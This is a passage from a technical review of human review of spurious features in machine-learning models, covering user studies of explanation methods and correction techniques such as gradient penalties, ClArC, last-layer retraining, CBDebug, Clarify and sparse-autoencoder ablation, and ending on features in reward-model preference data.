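The low ratings in the first two rows are partly reassuring, although some testers still recommended the faulty model, which is wrong retention. The last row shows both errors. Testers who saw Integrated Gradients rated the faulty model slightly above the sound one, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance. The fall in the sound model's rating from 3.88 to 2.81 was statistically significant. The model was the same in both cases, so the choice of heatmap alone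 made testers less willing to recommend it.

All the participants in this study could recognise a dog. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about and where they can't check the predictions.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Published demonstrations make explanations look much better at finding shortcuts than these ratings suggest. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) think this is because researchers who give demonstrations usually know or suspect the shortcut in advance. To test this, they planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate the stage of development. They then added the tag to other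 X-rays, and called the model spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the tagged class. They called a model normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the planted signals.

The explanations could expose the tag only to someone who already had it in mind, for a different reason in each case:

- A heatmap can highlight a tag only on an image that has one. When Adebayo and colleagues used tagged X-rays, the spurious model's heatmaps were fairly similar to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. An untagged X-ray has no tag to mark.
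- A concept test covers only the concepts that the reviewer supplies. Someone who supplied just the bones of the hand and wrist would have got similar scores from the spurious and normal models.
- A third method ranks the training images by how much they influenced a prediction. It brings up tagged images if the reviewer starts with a tagged image. One common check on the ranking, the share of influential images that belong to the correct class, improved when the model was spurious, so it could give false reassurance.

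The heatmap evidence is a little weaker than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. For three of the four heatmap methods, the spurious and normal models' maps of untagged hand X-rays had a similarity below 0.4, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a reviewer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a strange map of an untagged hand would not suggest a hospital tag.

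Some shortcuts went undetected even when the reviewer knew about them. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against the ideal map. Searching for concepts automatically did not solve the problem either. A program that cuts images into segments and proposes each as a concept isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested. It was ineffective for the blur and for a pattern of stripes.

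Listing what a model uses can help reviewers recognise spurious features, because they don't have to guess them first. Wong and colleagues examined a classifier of abusive comments whose developers had trained it to stop treating the names of social groups as a sign of abuse. They gave it a sparse last layer and displayed the words that activated each feature. Words for identity groups made up 43% of those shown for features that counted against abuse, so the model now had the opposite bias. Adding "christianity" to the end of an abusive comment made the model call it harmless 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% with the original last layer, where the bias was much harder to spot. The display worked because the features could be shown as words that anyone can read, which would not be possible for a feature such as a blurred background.

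### What a warning does

Adebayo and colleagues then repeated the dog-classifier task with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images, or predictions alone. The table gives the median rating for each condition. A high rating again means that people would recommend the model.

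| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the spurious model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores can help people detect a visible shortcut they know to look for.

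The normal model's ratings complicate this conclusion. Among participants with concept scores, the warning lowered the spurious model's median from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the normal model's from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. These participants seem to have become more suspicious of both models rather than better at telling a good model from a bad one. They resemble a reviewer who lowers the removal threshold t, which reduces wrong retention but increases wrong removal. People who saw only predictions also rated the normal model lower after a warning, and they rated the spurious one higher. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test this comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

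### Agreement among reviewers, and language models as reviewers

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still check whether reviewers agree. The radiologists agreed about tubes and wires, but they were not judging whether a model should use them. The crowd studies mostly settle that question by majority vote, so a feature that splits five workers three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agree. Singla and Feizi describe unanimous cases, such as a neuron that responds to a spider's legs, but these are easy ones. They also report 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each, which makes about 1,160 judgements, or one per feature instead of five, so their figures are not quite consistent. Wong and colleagues gave more weight to confident workers, which helps only if confident workers are more often right.

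Language models could review far more features than people can. Müller and colleagues argue that a person has to make the final decision, because a model learns only the statistics of its dataset and has little information about the world beyond it. This reason applies to their autoencoder, but much less to a large language model, which has learned from a very wide range of text.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for sparse autoencoder latents that control personality traits, such as extraversion, in a language model's writing. They strengthened and weakened each candidate latent, and a second language model judged whether the trait shifted as expected in the resulting answers. The researchers also had people check these judgements. They kept a latent only if strengthening it steadily moved the trait in one direction.

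Zhang and colleagues needed to know whether a latent changes a trait, which a reader can judge from the text. A judge that does this well might still be poor at recognising shortcuts, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the deployment distribution, which a reader can't learn from the model's output.

### Rejecting sound features

None of these studies measured how often people reject a valid feature. Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts in both of their studies, so they knew the right answers, but they asked participants to judge whole models. Singla and Feizi, and Wong and colleagues, collected judgements of individual features but had no independent answers to check them against. The closest evidence is the low ratings people gave sound models after a warning or when shown an unhelpful heatmap.

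Explanations themselves can also wrongly suggest that a model relies on a spurious feature. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged images to normal models, which ignored the tag, the heatmaps still partly resembled an ideal map marking only the tag. Similarity scores were 0.46 to 0.61 for hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. A reviewer who trusted these heatmaps would conclude that the model relied on the tag. Trying to remove the tag's influence might then do little harm, since the model already ignored it, but rejecting the model would discard everything it had learned correctly. Concept scores were less prone to this error.

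A small change in the instructions can lead people to label a sound feature as spurious. In an early version of their study, Singla and Feizi told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. A developer who acted on those answers would have removed a feature that helps identify dogs. Singla and Feizi changed the rule to count a feature as core if it was part of the object.

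The new rule keeps limbs from being labelled spurious, but it labels everything outside the object spurious, however useful it may be. For drakes (male ducks), the spurious features included water. Adding noise to the region of any spurious feature lowered a standard classifier's accuracy on drakes by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to the region of any core feature lowered it by at most 4.6. The classifier therefore depends on the surroundings. Whether it should depends on the images it will be used on, and the workers had no information about those. If nearly all the ducks in deployment are on water, removing the water feature could be a serious mistake, yet the study would still count the workers as correct for calling it spurious.

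The useful features in these studies were also familiar, such as a dog's body or the bones of a hand. People might reject useful features much more often when they are unfamiliar. To test this, researchers could plant two patterns that people cannot name, one that keeps predicting the label in deployment and one that stops. They would let reviewers answer "I do not know", and count separately how often reviewers kept the bad pattern and how often they rejected the good one.

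The missing number, how often reviewers reject sound features, matters because sound features may greatly outnumber shortcuts. Workers called about 14% of the features in Salient ImageNet spurious. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, 140 of them spurious, and a reviewer catches 90% of the spurious ones, or 126. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 860 sound features, 43 removals are wrong. If the reviewer rejects 20%, 172 are wrong, which is more than half of all removals.

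## Methods that turn a reviewer's judgement into a corrected model

After a reviewer rejects a feature, a developer still has to remove it from the model. Features are spread over weights that many of them share, so one can't be deleted like a line of code. Researchers have devised methods that change the training loss, the training examples, the model's activations or its last layer. Each method requires the reviewer's judgement in a particular form, which limits what a reviewer can do about a feature they don't understand.

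### Penalties on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss. The reviewer goes through training examples and marks the pixels or words that should not matter. The mark A_nd is 1 if input value d is irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σ y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁·Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂·Σ θ_i²

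Here y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k, ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives that class, and θ_i are the model's weights. The first term penalises wrong answers and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term contains the input gradient, which measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if one input value changed slightly. This term grows whenever a marked value influences those log probabilities.

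The penalty is soft because human marks can be imprecise, so the model may still use a marked value if the data strongly favour it. Its strength, λ₁, is hard to choose by the usual method of checking accuracy on held-out data, because those data often contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network scored about 96% on the test, the same as it does on digits without squares.

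Marking examples can take a lot of work. On a set of tiny coloured pictures that could be classified by either of two rules, the reviewer had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included marked examples.

An unmarked pixel carries no penalty, whether the reviewer approved of it, was unsure about it or never looked at it. Ross and colleagues suggest graded marks as a future extension. Because the penalty squares the mark, a mark of 0.5 would carry a quarter of the full penalty. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues keep the general approach but constrain influence functions instead of input gradients. Influence functions estimate how training examples affect a prediction.

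When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues train a series of models. After each model is trained, a program marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and the next model has to find another way to classify the examples. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained without grey squares, though some later models began to use the squares again. Nobody has to suspect a shortcut in advance, but the expert still has to understand the models' reasons to choose among them.

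### Corrected examples

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, correct the data instead of the loss. Their method, CAIPI, repeats five steps:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example that should be informative, often one the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method called LIME shows which parts of the example mattered. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model to the network's answers on altered copies of the example.
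3. The user checks both. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it and leaves the explanation alone. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts.
4. For each marked part, the program makes c copies of the example with that part randomised or replaced, and gives them the same label.
5. The program adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

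The copies can make a linear classifier ignore an irrelevant feature. Suppose its score is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ and only φ₁ is relevant. Two copies have the same φ₁ and the same label, but φ₂ is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. It gives the same score to all the examples of one class that lie closest to the boundary. If both copies are among these, their scores are equal, so w₂ must be zero.

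On small pictures of clothes, a network trained without corrections scored 97.8% on the training set and 48.2% on the test set. Adding one copy per marked part raised the test score to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues did about as well, at 85.3%, but CAIPI works with any kind of model. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues used this type of interaction to let a scientist revise a model for plant phenotyping, the measurement of plants' traits.

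The user can mark only the parts that LIME shows, and LIME shows only a few. Someone also has to divide the input into parts beforehand, which is easy for words but much harder for a faint texture that covers a whole X-ray. A user who is unsure about a part can only leave it unmarked, and the model keeps using it.

### Directions inside the model

The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods can handle features that have no specific location in the image. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) compares three of them. In each, the reviewer labels some images t = 1 if they contain the unwanted feature and t = 0 if they don't. A program uses these labels to find a direction h in the activations a(x) of one layer.

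Concept tests find such a direction with a linear classifier, but the direction that best separates the two sets of images may not be the one in which the feature moves the activations. Suppose that neuron 1 contains the unwanted feature plus noise, and neuron 2 contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the noise, although adding the feature to an image changes only neuron 1. Dreyer and colleagues instead correlate each neuron with the labels:

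h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

A bar denotes an average. Neuron 2 does not correlate with the labels, so it drops out. In tests with one network, this direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the true average change in activations, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from classifiers and other regression methods.

The three methods use h differently:

- **Projective ClArC** changes the activations while the model is in use, with no retraining. It replaces a(x) with a(x) + γ(x)·h, and chooses γ(x) so that the activation along h equals the average for images without the feature.
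- **Augmentive ClArC** uses the same formula during further training, but moves every image to the average for images with the feature. Since the feature then seems to be present everywhere, it no longer helps to predict the label.
- **Right Reason ClArC** adds a penalty, (∇_a f(a(x)) · h)², where f is the part of the model after the chosen layer. The penalty grows if a small step along h would change the output. The developer has to freeze the earlier layers, or h would stop matching the feature.

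In one test, Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays from a single age group, so that brightness revealed the age. One network was 49.8% accurate on brightened test images. Ross and colleagues' penalty did not change this accuracy, because brightness affects every pixel and so the mask had to cover the whole image. Right Reason ClArC raised the accuracy to 77.7% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

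Right Reason ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy on images with the shortcut in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. It lowered one network's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 78.7%, although Dreyer and colleagues say it did not significantly hurt clean accuracy. Projective ClArC lowered the same network's clean accuracy to 19.7%. The researchers attribute such losses to the shortcut being entangled with useful features.

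A reviewer can label a feature without seeing it. Dreyer and colleagues hid a barely noticeable text message in the last bits of the pixel values of some skin photographs. Right Reason ClArC still raised one network's accuracy on such images from 34.9% to 57.0%. The researchers knew which photographs to label because they had altered them. In a hospital, a record of which scanner took each image could serve the same purpose, but it would not help with a texture of unknown origin.

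The penalty can also apply to only one class, so a model can stop using a timestamp to recognise a fish but keep using similar shapes to recognise a digital clock. A developer could penalise a feature less if the reviewer was unsure about it, although Dreyer and colleagues choose the penalty's strength based on accuracy, not the reviewer's confidence.

### Edited curves and retrained last layers

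An additive model, such as the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, computes b + Σ f_j(x_j), where each f_j is a curve that a doctor can read. The developer corrects the model by redrawing a curve. Setting the asthma term to zero removes asthma's direct effect on the predicted risk and leaves every other term unchanged. The interactive tool GAM Changer displays the curves and lets people flatten, smooth or otherwise reshape them.

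Editing by hand gives the reviewer more precise control than any other method here. A doctor who is only half convinced can lower a curve halfway. But the developer should not retrain the model after deleting a term, because other features that correlate with asthma could then take over some of its effect. The method also requires inputs that are individually meaningful, such as a patient's age, so it does not work on pixels.

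Last-layer retraining does not require the reviewer to judge individual features. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), proposed by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, the developer refits only the last layer of the network, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The reviewer supplies the labels needed to assemble this data. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, so the reviewer records the background as well as the type of bird.

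This gives four groups of images, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) found that its own implementation of DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 63.4% to 78.7% on Waterbirds, and from 31.1% to 90.6% on CelebA's hair colours, where the shortcut is gender. Two versions of DFR from an earlier study, which the paper quotes for comparison, reached only 63.9% and 51.3% on Waterbirds, so the details of the retraining matter a great deal.

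DFR weights unexplained features by how well they predict on balanced data, so a texture that nobody can name keeps its weight if it still helps there. But someone has to know the shortcut to balance the data, and a shortcut that nobody recorded can keep its weight just as a sound feature does.

### CBDebug and its six users

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) deals with models that score an image on a list of concepts and then predict the label from those scores. The reviewer sees an explanation of each concept and either keeps it or marks it for removal. A program deletes the marked concepts, and the paper's method, CBDebug, then retrains the model in three stages, which keep it from learning the same shortcut again through other concepts.

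In the labelling step, the original model scores every training image on the marked concepts, so the reviewer judges at most a couple of hundred concepts instead of thousands of images.

**Reweight.** The program makes a second copy of the data and shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between them and the marked concepts. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair of label and concept scores came from the shuffled copy. Each image gets the weight

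u = η/(1 − η)

Suppose half the birds in the Waterbirds dataset are waterbirds and 95% of each type are on the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so their weight is 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so their weight is 10. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the bird.

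To augment the data, the program alters many of the images with low weights, which are those that fit the shortcut. It pastes in patches that show marked concepts, or blends in a picture of one, and keeps the images' labels. For example, it might add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water.

Six computer science graduate students each did one debugging session. They reviewed two kinds of model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM, on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. PIP-Net had about 100 to 200 concepts, shown as image patches, while Post-hoc CBM had roughly 10 to 30, given in words such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". The instructions, which explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, were to mark patches that did not focus on the right object and words that seemed irrelevant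 or non-causal.

The table gives the average worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

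Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that Post-hoc CBM had too few useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts, such as water and bamboo, in place of the ones the students had removed.

The largest gain, 26 percentage points, comes from Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. It is also the least certain result, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. Reweighting without augmentation did slightly better there, at 55.6%. The gains of 5 to 8 points in the other three rows are a more reliable guide to what a developer could expect.

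Enouen and Galhotra had two students review each trained model. The students' agreement was 97.9% and 82.4% for the image patches, but only 51.4% and 44.8% for the words. If these figures count every concept on the list, the agreement on words is about what two people would reach by tossing coins. CBDebug still improved the models, perhaps because reviewers need to mark only some of the background concepts to identify most of the images that fit the shortcut.

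The students could not answer "I do not know", and the study did not count how many sound concepts they removed. It used datasets with known shortcuts and scored the models on groups defined by those shortcuts. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may keep a supposedly spurious concept that will work in practice. But a student with no information about deployment cannot make that decision.

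In another test, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students and had to label each concept as either spurious or not. It removed more concepts than the students did. On CelebA, retraining after these removals raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Clarify and plain language

In Clarify, the user describes the model's errors instead of its features. The screen shows images from one class, separated into those the model got right and those it got wrong. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

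CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, compares the user's phrase with every image. The program then displays an error score of 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), where accuracy is how well these matches separate the errors of the model being debugged from its correct answers, with the two groups weighted equally. A phrase that separates them with 80% accuracy scores 0.6, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The user can try other phrases to raise the score.

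The program then divides the training images of that class into those that match the phrase, D₁, and those that do not, D₂. It retrains the last layer to minimise

max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

where L is the average loss. The model can lower this number only by improving on whichever set it handles worse.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 native English speakers online who had some programming experience but were not required to know machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. With the participants' phrases, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training, and 83.7% on CelebA, compared with 65.8% for training that gave the classes equal weight. Participants also noticed that the CelebA model often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, which the dataset's group labels do not record.

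These averages are optimistic because they include only each person's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues picked by worst-group accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires the group labels that Clarify is supposed to make unnecessary. In normal use, the program would pick the phrase with the highest error score, which might be a different one. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell from 96.0% to 84.1%, a large drop for a gain of 6.4 points in the worst group.

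Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves to find 31 weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every one on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They measured the improvement on the same validation images in which they had found the weaknesses, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

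Some of the 31 phrases do not describe spurious features. The phrase for briards, a breed of sheepdog with a long coat, was "shaggy dog". A method that deletes features could seriously harm the model if it acted on this phrase. Clarify only trains the model to do well both on briards that match the phrase and on briards that do not, so a poor description is less dangerous than wrongly removing a feature.

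Clarify's main limitation is its reliance on language. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot help with failures that people cannot describe briefly, and that CLIP covers specialised fields such as medical imaging poorly. Some users could find only very obvious patterns. A user who sees no pattern cannot record that the errors remain unexplained.

### Generated images and muted latents

*Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model by adding new training images and deletes nothing. Crowd workers look at heatmaps and write down one concept that misled the model and one that it should have used. In one example, a model mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the worker suggested the camera as the concept to use instead. The method then prompts an image generator for an art studio containing a camera.

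A scoring rule gives higher scores to generated images for which the model's predictions are uncertain and that do not resemble the misleading concepts. The original model's accuracy was 86.75% on twelve kinds of indoor scene. Adding 1,500 selected images raised it to 89.92%, while adding 1,500 images without selection lowered it to 86.44%.

When GPT-4 supplied the concepts, accuracy reached only 87.42%, and Chai and colleagues conclude that people remain crucial. But they asked GPT-4 only for ten typical concepts per scene, whereas the workers saw the images and heatmaps, so the comparison does not show how well a language model would do with the same information. They also report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the model stopped using the leather bag or simply benefited from more pictures of art studios.

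The system flags heatmap regions whose scores vary when parts of the network are switched off at random, and gives them priority for human checking. This covers uncertainty about the heatmap, but a worker who is unsure whether the camera is a valid concept has no comparable way to flag that doubt.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues) describes a way to suppress features without retraining the classifier, intended for medical diagnosis. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations just before the last layer. The reviewer labels a small number of images according to whether they show the shortcut, for example a coloured bandage next to a mole. A program then finds the 1% of latents that correlate most strongly with those labels, sets them to zero, and passes the reconstructed activations to the last layer. SHIFT and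 concept ablation fine-tuning also suppress internal features, but in language models.

In the skin images, bandages appear in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. If the labelled images had the same imbalance, latents that detect cancer would also correlate with bandages, and the program might mute them. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by labelling equal numbers of benign and malignant images with and without bandages, or by using only benign images.

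With 25 labelled images per group, a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on the skin images rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. The worst group was malignant moles with bandages, so the original model missed most of these cancers. DFR reached only 20.6% with the same labels, but 73.0% with 200 labels per group.

The advantage of muting latents over DFR depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older network, muting latents reached 58.9% on the same images with 200 labels per group, while DFR reached 66.1%. On Waterbirds, muting latents in AlexNet did worse than DFR at every number of labels.

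Ahsan and colleagues report that ResNet50's accuracy on Waterbirds stayed roughly level until they had muted over 70% of the latents, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that a developer could mute many legitimate features without noticeably changing accuracy on this test, so a stable score is poor evidence that the program chose the right latents.

### How the methods treat doubt

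| Method | What the reviewer supplies | Can the reviewer express doubt? | What happens to unmarked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Irrelevant pixels or words in individual examples | No, though graded marks are possible in principle | No penalty, so the model may rely on them more |
| CAIPI | Correct labels and irrelevant parts of explanations | No | They stay, including any that LIME does not show |
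| ClArC | Labels for images that contain the unwanted feature | Only indirectly, through a weaker penalty | They stay, but may weaken if they overlap with the unwanted direction |
| Edited additive model | A new curve for a feature | Yes, by changing the curve partway | They keep their curves exactly |
| Last-layer retraining | Class and shortcut labels for a balanced set of examples | No | They gain or lose weight according to how well they predict on that set |
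| CBDebug | A decision to keep or remove each concept | No | They stay available, and retraining changes their weights |
| Clarify | A phrase that describes the errors in one class | No, but the user can test several phrases | Retraining changes their weights |
| Concept alignment with generated images | One misleading and one valid concept per image | No | They stay, but new images may change how well they predict |
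| Muted latents | Labels for images that show the shortcut | No | They stay unless they correlate with the shortcut |

Most of these methods keep a feature if the reviewer says nothing about it. This protects both sound features that nobody understands and shortcuts that nobody noticed. The developer can't tell afterwards whether the reviewer approved a kept feature, couldn't judge it, or never examined it.

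A partial correction, such as a half-lowered curve, does not solve this problem. Suppose a developer suppresses a fraction s of a feature that will fail in deployment with probability p, and that the harm is proportional to the amount suppressed or kept. If R is again the harm from wrongly removing the feature and K the harm from wrongly keeping it, the expected harm is s·(1 − p)·R + (1 − s)·p·K. This is linear in s, so expected harm is lowest at full removal or full retention, unless the two have equal expected harm. Suppressing half of a doubtful feature makes the worst outcome less bad but does not reduce expected harm below that of the better full option. Only better evidence about p can do that, and a list of doubtful features at least shows the developer where to look for it.

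## Reviewing features inside language models and reward models

A list of doubtful features helps a developer only if someone can examine each feature separately. This is hard in a language model, a network that predicts the next word or piece of a word, because most of its neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated text. Researchers therefore tend to review the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This approach worked well on a small classifier with an obvious shortcut. Reward models, which score other models' answers, are harder to review because people disagree about which features these models should use. Autoencoders also introduce errors, so a latent may be unreadable because of the autoencoder rather than the model.

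### How activations become latents

Let x be the list of numbers that one layer of a language model outputs for one word. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, decompose it as

x = Σ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i, or how much of that direction the autoencoder detects in x. The constant b is the same for every word, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder does not reproduce. The reconstruction x̂ leaves out ε(x), and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖ + λ·Σ|fᵢ(x)|. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to x, and the second pushes most latents to zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many latents as x has numbers, but on average only 3 to 215 were active at once, depending on the layer.

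Reviewers can examine a latent by reading the passages that activate it, but they can't do this for the error term, which made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Part of a shortcut could therefore be in the error term, where reviewers would miss it.

### SHIFT on professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested a method called SHIFT on short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Last-layer retraining would need some balanced examples like these to correct the classifier, but SHIFT does without them:

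1. A program estimates how much the classifier's error on the training data would change if each latent were zero, and keeps the latents with large effects. There were 67.
2. A person reads the passages that activate each latent most, along with the words whose probability changes most when the latent is off, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
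3. The program sets those latents to zero.
4. The developer can then retrain the linear classifier on the original, unbalanced data.

One of the 55 latents responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. A latent that responded to "nurse" and "RN" was kept. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if gender had no influence.

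| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Human reviewers did better on the worst group than an automatic ranking that had access to the gender labels, when each removed 55 latents. This is good evidence that people can pick out unwanted features one by one under very favourable conditions. SHIFT does not require reviewers to know the shortcut in advance, but these reviewers had built the dataset around it, and pronouns and first names are easy to recognise.

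SHIFT depended on latents that people could interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up because they couldn't tell which to remove. Machine-learning researchers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, and gave the latents that mattered most for this task an average of 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. Latents picked at random averaged 52.8, so a task that depended on more typical latents could be much harder to review.

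SHIFT removes latents after the classifier has learned to use them, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning intervenes while a language model is still learning from new data. At each training step, it removes an unwanted direction v, of length one, by replacing the activations x with x − (x·v)v. The model can't reduce its loss by using that direction, which pushes it towards another solution. The reviewer's judgement therefore affects everything the model learns from the new data, and restoring the direction afterwards might not undo a mistake.

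### The spurious correlation removal score

SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a score based on SHIFT. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a test in which a classifier learns to predict a target such as profession from data where gender is a spurious feature. The test then sets the latents that encode gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A high score means that the autoencoder stores gender in latents separate from those for profession, so removing them does little harm to the classifier's ability to predict profession.

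Dividing the gain from removing latents by the gain from training on balanced data puts such results on a common scale. For SHIFT without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Brzozowski and Chung used the score to evaluate a new way of training autoencoders. Each latent has one direction that detects it in the activations and another that writes it into the reconstruction, and their method forces the inner product of the two to equal one. On Pythia-160M, this improved the score at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the method scored slightly worse when about 110 latents or fewer were active at once, and better when more were. They suggest that the benefit grows as the autoencoder has to be more selective, but this does not fit the Gemma result, because an autoencoder with more active latents is less selective.

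The score tests for entanglement. The benchmark specifies the unwanted attribute, so an autoencoder can score well even if no reviewer could have recognised the latents that encode it. Small differences in score also call for caution, because work by Chanin found noise in several benchmark metrics for autoencoders (cited in Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*).

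### What preference data teach a reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. If it scores the answers R(A) and R(B), it predicts that people will prefer answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance that they will prefer A. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, so any feature that raises the score can affect how the language model writes.

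Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find these features in the data before anyone trains a reward model. They represent each answer as a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has just 32 latents, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each latent after seeing five pairs that activate it strongly. A second language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the latent if the results do not correlate significantly with its activations. They then estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

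They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public website) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
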